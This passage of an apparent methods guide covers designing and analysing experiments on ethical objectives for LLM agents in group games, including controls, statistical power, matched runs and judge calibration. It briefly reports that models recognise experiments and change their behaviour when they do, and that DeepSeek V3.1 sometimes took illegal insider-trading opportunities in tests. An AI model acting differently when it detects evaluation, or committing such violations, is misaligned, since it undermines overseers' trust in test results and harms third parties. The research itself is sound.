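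That figure is an average over five models. Three had large gaps, and two had almost no gap or a slightly negative one. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 2 27B, two of the models with large gaps, correctly reported the user's lack of colour preference at least 97 percent of the time, so a manipulation check based on self-reports would have missed the problem.

The prompts also stated that the brochure colours were random, but the colours still affected the models' choices. This is evidence against relying on Gui and Toubia's remedy in every setting.

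Other remedies failed or had serious costs:

- Detailed life stories for the users still left unwanted shifts in 40.5 to 71.1 percent of worlds.
- Allowing the model to answer that the user was indifferent either left the shift large or, in OLMo 2 32B, cut the intended effect to between 13 and 29 percent of its original size.
- Swapping the colours in half the runs cancelled the gap on average, but in four of the five models the combined estimate was less than 90 percent of the estimate without colours.
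- Blocking part of the models' access to the risk description while they compared the options cut the average unwanted shift from 0.328 to 0.096, but nearly halved the intended effect.

The last result fits the explanation that the models use the whole description when they compare options. That explanation would apply equally to an agent's objective, although risk and phone cases are far from ethics and these models were choosing for imaginary users. Adding "You have no particular attitude to risk" to a utilitarian prompt may therefore achieve little. A game in which risk doesn't matter, such as a single round of the contribution game, would be safer. The experimenter should also remove irrelevant cues. If the shared pot is called the "Green Fund", an ethical agent may give more because of the name.

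### Negative controls for an ethical objective

A negative control for the focal agent has to be something that the ethical objective gives it no reason to change. The experimenter can ask disposable copies of the agent the control questions, as with a manipulation check.

| Control | Side effect that it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two phone-case colours | A general change of character | The change may not matter in the game |
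| Sums as hard as those in the game | A change in effort or accuracy | A strong model may get them all right in both arms |
| A description of a bicycle | A change in tone or length | The agent may write differently to partners |
| A certain 5 points or an even chance of 10, with nobody else affected | A change in attitude to risk | An objective to maximise a total may itself imply neutrality towards risk |

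Arithmetic is a better control than general knowledge for checking whether an ethical objective makes an agent less able. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) altered Qwen3-8B's internal activity to make it express Chinese social values more strongly, and the model's scores on general knowledge tests fell. They fell most in the humanities, where questions may be closely related to values. An ethical objective could affect answers about history or law in the same way without reducing the agent's ability.

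The table uses the length of a bicycle description as a negative control, rather than message length in the game, because a utilitarian agent has a good reason to write longer game messages if they can persuade its partners to contribute. If the agent also writes more about the bicycle, the objective text has probably made it wordier in general.

A failed control shows that the objective had a side effect, but doesn't prove that the side effect caused the group's behaviour. Suppose the utilitarian agent writes 90 words per message and the agent with no objective writes 40. The experimenter can repeat both arms with a limit of 40 words per message. If the difference in group behaviour stays the same, longer messages don't explain it. If the difference shrinks, the cause is still uncertain, because the limit may have removed arguments that followed from the objective.

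Experimenters should count decreases as well as increases. Pan and colleagues also worked with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. They recorded how its internal activity changed with each value, then added those changes to its activity while it answered questions, a technique called activation steering. Judges compared the steered answers with ordinary ones, so 50 percent means no difference and a lower figure means a decrease. With simple steering, the judges saw more emphasis on the intended value in 55.2 percent of comparisons and on the other values in 49.4 percent. A mathematical correction for the overlap between values raised the first figure to 56.8 percent and lowered the second to 42.9 percent.

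The researchers score selectivity by subtracting the second figure from the first. The correction raises this score from 5.9 to 14.0 points, mostly by weakening the other values, whose figure falls from 49.4 to 42.9 percent. That fall is a worse result for an experiment that needs those values to stay the same.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering (2026)* is a useful guide to organising the controls. It steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and recorded how steering each one affected all the others. It included a behaviour only if steering had reliably changed that behaviour. A similar table for ethical objectives would have a row for each objective and a column for each control, and would show whether the utilitarian text changes the agent's attitude to risk more than a selfish or neutral text does.

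These experiments also need to record refusals. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. The model often refused, but did so much less when the prompt gave it a personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable. If an ethical text changes how often agents refuse to play, dropping the refusals would leave different kinds of runs in the two arms. Counting each refusal as an outcome avoids this, although it is hard to assign a refusal a value on the same scale as contributions.

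### Guessing the purpose of the experiment

Many of the games that researchers use to test language models appear in the models' training data. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* tested whether six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could identify what published simulations were designed to study from their instructions. The models succeeded in 65.2 percent of cases overall and in about 84 percent for social dilemmas and other strategic games. They succeeded in about 91 percent for games about public goods and shared resources, which make up most of the games in experiments on ethical objectives.

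The problem may be growing, since older models such as GPT-4o identified the purpose less often than newer ones, in 50.8 percent of cases in a pilot study. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the choice of papers. The test also told the models to look for a purpose, and an agent that can identify the purpose when asked won't necessarily think about it during a game.

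The audit also tested whether concealing an experiment's purpose changes behaviour, by repeating an experiment on balance theory, which predicts, among other things, that people befriend their enemies' enemies. When the prompt listed who liked whom, agents often named the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7 percent of groups of three ended in a balanced pattern. When agents had to work out the relationships through conversation, only 34.4 percent did.

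Besides changing the agents' awareness, the new version gave them different personalities and less direct information. A follow-up introduced the changes in turn. Conversation alone made little difference, but the fall reached 14 points with varied personalities and 26 with the purpose concealed. If these figures are cumulative, as their match with the total fall suggests, concealing the purpose accounts for about 12 points.

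Bose provides a more direct test, based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. A model judged the length of lines after five scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer. Gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. It often stated the right answer before giving the wrong one. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case. As Bose notes, the name might have acted as an instruction to conform, so the result doesn't prove that a model would conform if it recognised the experiment itself.

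The same study shows that the effect of a value can depend on how familiar the task is. Bose added a sentence saying the agent is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and also tested an invented task in which agents matched strings of symbols. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model conformed when the prompt named the Asch experiment.

| Model | Task | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
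|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Symbols | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Symbols | 39.2 | 85.8 |

The sentence had a large effect on Llama in the famous task but hardly any in the invented one, so testing only the famous task would have been misleading. gpt-oss-120B showed the reverse pattern, because it already conformed so often in the famous task that the sentence could hardly raise the rate. Tests of an ethical objective should therefore include at least one unfamiliar version of the game, with a new story and new names for the moves but the same payoffs. This makes the results harder to compare with earlier studies, and the new story may have associations of its own.

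Agents' recognition of the game is most misleading when it differs between arms. If every agent recognises the game, the researcher may still learn how an objective affects agents that know they are in an experiment. But "You are a utilitarian" can itself reveal that the study is about ethics, and the focal agent may then act more generously because it has guessed what the researcher expects. Asking copies of the agent from each arm to guess the study's purpose would show whether this has happened. A plain rule about the total payoff may reveal less, but it would no longer test the effect of calling the agent a utilitarian.

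## How many runs are needed and how to analyse them

Every extra arm, control and version of the game takes runs away from the main comparison. Many of the experiments described so far had only three to five runs per condition, and some looked larger than they were because the researchers counted agents or rounds instead of groups.

### Counting groups instead of agents

Agents in a group respond to one another, so their results aren't independent evidence. If one agent happens to give nothing in round one, its partners may give less in round two, and contributions may stay low for the rest of the game. Forty low contributions from that group would then all result from one chance decision.

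*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating measurements from a single run as independent observations. In its example, a network simulation that tracks a million data packets in one run still provides only one independent observation. The safe default is to summarise each run with one number and compare those numbers. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated online forum 30 times with identical settings because chance events can make the same forum develop differently.

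The design effect measures how much evidence this dependence costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of agents per group, and ρ is the within-group correlation, which measures how closely agents in the same group resemble each other compared with agents in different groups. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of observations.

Hu and colleagues added scripted altruists to groups of ten. They ran 108 groups, three for each of 36 combinations of conditions. Excluding the scripted agents, they analysed 972 agents, an average of nine per group. The effective sample size depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between agents in the same group.

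| Within-group correlation | Design effect | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 972 |
| 0.129 | 2.0 | 478 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 194 |
| 1 | 9 | 108 |

The 0.129 is the highest correlation that *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) reports for groups of eight copies of a Qwen3 model, and the lowest is −0.079. A negative correlation means that agents in the same group differ more than agents in different groups, as might happen if they divide up roles. Nobody has reported ρ for Hu and colleagues' groups, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but agents that match each other's contributions could easily have a correlation that high.

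Zheng and colleagues also tested whether interaction changes the agents. The copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had no discussion. But copies that spent the same number of rounds writing alone showed at least three quarters of this extra shift in each of the two scenarios, and the remaining difference could be chance. The result is therefore less direct evidence for comparing whole runs than the correlations are. A shift that affected every agent equally wouldn't make agents in the same group more alike.

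Hu and colleagues' statistical model partly allowed for dependence by giving each group its own starting level. It didn't give each group its own trend, even though the anchors' effect was a difference in trends. If groups vary in how fast contributions fall, the reported p-values are too small. Fitting one slope per group and comparing the 36 slopes at each number of anchors would avoid this.

The analysis of agents' vocabulary has a larger problem, because it appears to treat all 9,720 written answers as independent even though each group produced about 90 of them. The published averages and standard deviations come close to the reported F-values (which compare differences between conditions with variation within them) only under that assumption. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same group would give a design effect of 9.9, meaning that the variance of the averages would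 be 9.9 times as large. Correcting for this would cut the F-value for words about risk from 8.5 to 0.9, and the reported decline would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

### Repeats at temperature zero

A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses among possible next words. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so identical prompts should produce identical runs. Repeating such a run adds no independent observation to the sample.

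Backmann and colleagues found that the copies aren't perfect in practice. One reason, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), is that providers process many users' requests together and split the calculations across processors, which can slightly alter the results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise hardly affects words with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent will therefore repeat a move it is sure of, but may change one it is undecided about.

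In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.1 the same opportunity for illegal insider trading 300 times at temperature zero. It took the opportunity in 16 trials (5.3 percent), whereas a fully deterministic model would have done so in all of them or none.

Hu and colleagues used temperature zero throughout, so their three groups per combination may have been near-copies. In that case, the experiment had closer to 36 distinct groups than 108. It is better to use the temperature at which people will run the agents and to check that repeated runs differ.

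### How many runs to plan

Suppose half of all groups survive a resource game without an ethical objective, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 80 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent chance of a false positive and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of runs per arm is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

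where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two survival rates and *p̄* is their average. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.8, this gives (1.322 + 0.538)²/0.09 = 38.4, so the experiment needs 39 runs per arm. Fisher's exact test is more cautious and needs about 45. Halving the effect, to a rise from 50 to 65 percent, increases the requirement to 170.

Comparing survival rates takes many runs because each run gives only a yes or a no. Comparing an average, such as units contributed, takes roughly 16/*d*² runs per arm, where *d* is the expected difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. A difference of half a standard deviation therefore takes about 64 runs per arm. When ρ is high, adding agents to each group helps much less than adding groups.

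Three runs per arm are too few for almost any comparison. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to two arms of three, so even if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other, a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. So no two conditions with three runs each in Zhang and colleagues' simulated town could differ at the 5 percent level on this test.

Comparing matched runs can reduce the number of runs needed. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a framework for building social simulations, planned 16 matched configurations to detect an average difference of 0.90 standard deviations of the paired differences, using a significance threshold of 0.05/3 to account for three outcomes. An effect that large is unusual, and estimates from small pilots tend to be too high, so it is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter.

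### Matched seeds and seats

A seed sets the sequence of random numbers that a program will use. Giving both arms the same seed exposes them to the same luck, such as the same starting stock or speaking order. The benefit comes from the covariance between the two outcomes, *X* and *Y*:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2Cov(*X*, *Y*).

If outcomes have equal variance in the two arms and matched outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, matching halves the variance of the difference, and so halves the number of runs needed.

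Paired runs can quickly stop using the same random numbers for the same events. An ordinary generator produces its numbers in order. If the utilitarian agent sends one extra message, and the program draws a number to decide who replies, every later event gets a different number from its counterpart in the other arm. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes how paired simulations lose their covariance soon after the first difference. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, fix this by calculating each number from a label for the event that uses it, such as "run 12, round 4, speaking order", so an extra message doesn't change the numbers for other events.

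Using the same seed in both arms matches the game's random events but not the agents' words. As *Stochastic CHAOS* reports, OpenAI offers a seed setting but warns that identical requests may still produce different outputs. Even if the seed made outputs fully reproducible, the agents wouldn't stay matched, because the focal agents have different prompts and their partners soon see different moves. This mismatch doesn't bias the average difference between arms.

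The focal agent's seat also matters. "Player 1" may speak first or appear at the top of every list, and partners may pay more attention to it. If the focal agent always sits there, the result may hold only for that seat, so the focal agent should occupy each seat equally often in every arm. Spillover comparisons should likewise match partners by seat.

Runs should also alternate between arms, rather than finishing one arm before starting the next, because providers change their models. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, supposedly run on DeepSeek-V3, the runs with discussion called a model named "deepseek-chat" and the runs without it called "deepseek-v4-flash". The exact versions weren't recorded, so part of the difference between arms may be due to the models.

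### Analysing crossed experiments

A crossed design tests every combination of two or more factors, so each run provides evidence about all of them. Hu and colleagues had only three groups per combination but 36 at each number of anchors, a respectable sample for estimating the anchors' average effect. Interactions are harder to detect. With two factors of two levels each, finding that an effect is 5 units larger in one setting than in the other takes four times as many runs as finding an average effect of 5 units. The evidence that GPT-4.1 behaved unusually with two anchors and public contributions came from six groups.

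Researchers can use mixed-effects models to analyse every round while accounting for how the rounds are grouped. In an experiment on objectives, the model should include a random effect for each run and let the objective's effect vary between wordings. Leaving out this variation amounts to assuming that any other wording would have worked equally well.

The same issue arises in Willis and colleagues' mixtures of Collective and Selfish strategies. They drew 200 groups for each mixture from sets of 512 strategies. Two all-Collective groups of 256 would share about half their strategies, so the 200 results come from overlapping groups. These results show precisely how those 512 strategies perform, but they are weaker evidence about what the model would write next time.

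A permutation test, which shuffles the condition labels, makes fewer assumptions than a mixed-effects model. In Zheng and colleagues' budget experiment, all eight runs with discussion showed more change than any of the five without it. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 runs are labelled as having no discussion, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. For matched runs, the test should swap labels only within pairs.

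Testing many values or outcomes makes false positives more likely. Ten values and seven behaviours make 70 comparisons, and if no value had any effect, an average of 3.5 comparisons would have p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction is less severe and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, but all three are under Holm's. When Wang and Koch applied Holm's correction to 46 tests of how models respond to opposing moral views, 38 results remained significant.

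Naming one primary outcome in advance reduces the need to correct for multiple comparisons. Zheng and colleagues chose the personality questionnaire as their primary outcome but did not preregister that choice. Their other two measures, conformity and consistency, met the full criteria in only one of the two scenarios.

### When the configuration matters more than the objective

More runs make an estimate more precise for the model, prompt and settings tested. They provide no evidence about other configurations, where results can be very different.

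In Libert and colleagues' insider-trading test, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased DeepSeek V3.1's violations from 5.3 to 53.3 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed essentially none at any temperature. The researchers also gave nine models three workplace dilemmas, each in five paraphrases. With 100 trials per paraphrase, the standard error was at most 5 percentage points, yet how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a given choice differed by up to 99 points between paraphrases of the same dilemma. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points on at least one dilemma. These agents acted alone, so the figures don't show how much a group's outcome would vary.

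*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sensitivity when agents played each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a persona that wanted to maximise its own payoff. Cooperation was 76 points lower when the persona was written as a descriptive bulleted list than when it was written as a paragraph, with 30 runs of each. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms also increased cooperation, while changing how the prompt displayed past rounds had little effect.

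If the ethical text is laid out as a list and the neutral text as a paragraph, the layout alone could produce a large difference in behaviour. Using the same layout for both removes this confound, but the result may still depend on which layout is used.

Spreading the same number of runs over several wordings usually gives a more precise estimate than using one wording for all of them. Suppose an objective's effect on group payoff varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 units, and payoffs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8. With 40 runs per arm and one wording, the standard error for the effect of a typical wording is √(16 + 3.2) = 4.4 units, and adding runs cannot bring it below 4. With ten wordings and four runs of each per arm, it is √(1.6 + 3.2) = 2.2 units.

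Models and payoffs need the same treatment, but three models are too few to represent all models, so each model's results should be reported separately. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes should leave a claim intact and which may limit it. For example, a utilitarian effect is an artefact of the prompt if it disappears when a paragraph is reformatted as a list, but if it disappears when contributions start to shrink the pot, that may be evidence that the agent understood its objective.

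Other researchers also need enough detail to repeat the experiment. *ODD+LLM* calls for a description of how each prompt is assembled during a run, and the rules for reading, rejecting or resampling the model's answers. If the program silently turns an unreadable answer into a contribution of zero, an objective that makes agents write longer answers could appear to make them less generous. *Model Capacity Frontier* sets a good example by reporting that its program fell back on a default for at most 0.010 percent of responses.

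### Checking a language model used as a judge

Some outcomes, such as whether a message is cooperative, need a judgement. If another language model makes it, the researcher should compare a sample of its labels with people's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the two quantities to estimate. Sensitivity is the share of truly cooperative messages that the judge labels cooperative, and specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly labels uncooperative. The standard correction is

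true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and labels 46 percent of messages cooperative in the utilitarian arm and 38 percent in the neutral arm. The corrected rates are 37 and 26 percent, so the difference is larger than the judge's labels suggest. But if moral vocabulary causes more false positives in the utilitarian arm, lowering the judge's specificity there to 0.7, the corrected rate in that arm is 27 percent and the difference falls to about one percentage point.

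The researcher therefore needs a separate sample of human labels from each arm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about comparing models, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two close results. It also warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator in the correction formula is close to zero. The confidence interval should account for uncertainty in the judge's accuracy as well as variation between runs.

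The judge should be blind to the experimental condition. Wang and Koch hid the condition from a model that rated the quality of 546 arguments. In a group experiment, the researcher should remove the agents' prompts and any labels before judging, although the messages may still reveal the objective.

### A complete design for the contribution game

The hypothesis is that giving one of four agents, the focal agent, a utilitarian objective makes its partners contribute more. The agents play ten rounds, and each receives 10 new units per round. They see every contribution but can't send messages. The primary outcome is the partners' average contribution per round, which gives one number per run. Group payoff would be a worse choice because it is what a utilitarian agent is told to maximise, and it includes the focal agent's own contributions.

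| Focal agent | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian text | 96 |
| Neutral text | 96 |
| No added text | 48 |
| Self-interested text | 48 |
| Plain rule to maximise the total payoff | 48 |
| Script that always gives 10 | 48 |
| Script that always gives 0 | 48 |

The experiment has 1,296 runs and about 49,000 decisions across three models from different developers. All four agents in a group use the same model, at its normal temperature. Each main arm has 96 runs, one for each combination of 12 wordings, four seats and two payoff rules, in which the experimenter either doubles or triples the pot. The smaller arms use only the doubled pot. The program runs the arms in random order and matches each utilitarian run to a neutral run with the same seat, payoff rule and random events. It also pairs each utilitarian wording with one neutral wording of the same length and layout.

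The smallest effect of interest is 1 unit per partner per round. Suppose the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the difference between matched runs has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the eight differences for each wording then gives 12 averages with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²/8) = 0.87. The design would detect a true effect of 1 unit about 95 percent of the time in each model, and about 86 percent of the time in all three models at once. A separate pilot should test these assumptions and confirm that partners normally give between 2 and 8 units, so that contributions can rise or fall.

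Several checks show whether the experiment can test the hypothesis:

- Copies of the utilitarian agent, questioned before round one, should give 10 units when the pot doubles and nothing when it shrinks to 0.8 of its size.
- Copies of the partners should make the same choices in every arm before round one.
- Partners should give at least 1 unit more alongside the generous script than alongside the selfish one.
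- The focal agent's negative controls, such as its attitude to risk, should match between the two main arms.

The main analysis keeps every run, including those that fail a check. For each model, a permutation test reverses the signs of the 12 wording averages in all 4,096 possible combinations. A claim about all three models requires a p-value below 0.05 in each. Holm's correction is needed for a claim about any one model. It also applies to the secondary outcomes, which are the focal agent's contribution, the group's payoff and the lowest earner's payoff.

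The hypothesis fails for a model if the checks pass and the 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely below 1 unit. With no true effect, the interval would typically run from about −0.55 to 0.55, which is narrow enough to exclude an effect of 1 unit. An interval that includes both 0 and 1 is inconclusive. If partners respond to neither script, the experiment gives little evidence about the objective. If partners give more in the utilitarian arm but the focal agent's copies also contribute to the shrinking pot, the text has made the agent generous but not utilitarian.
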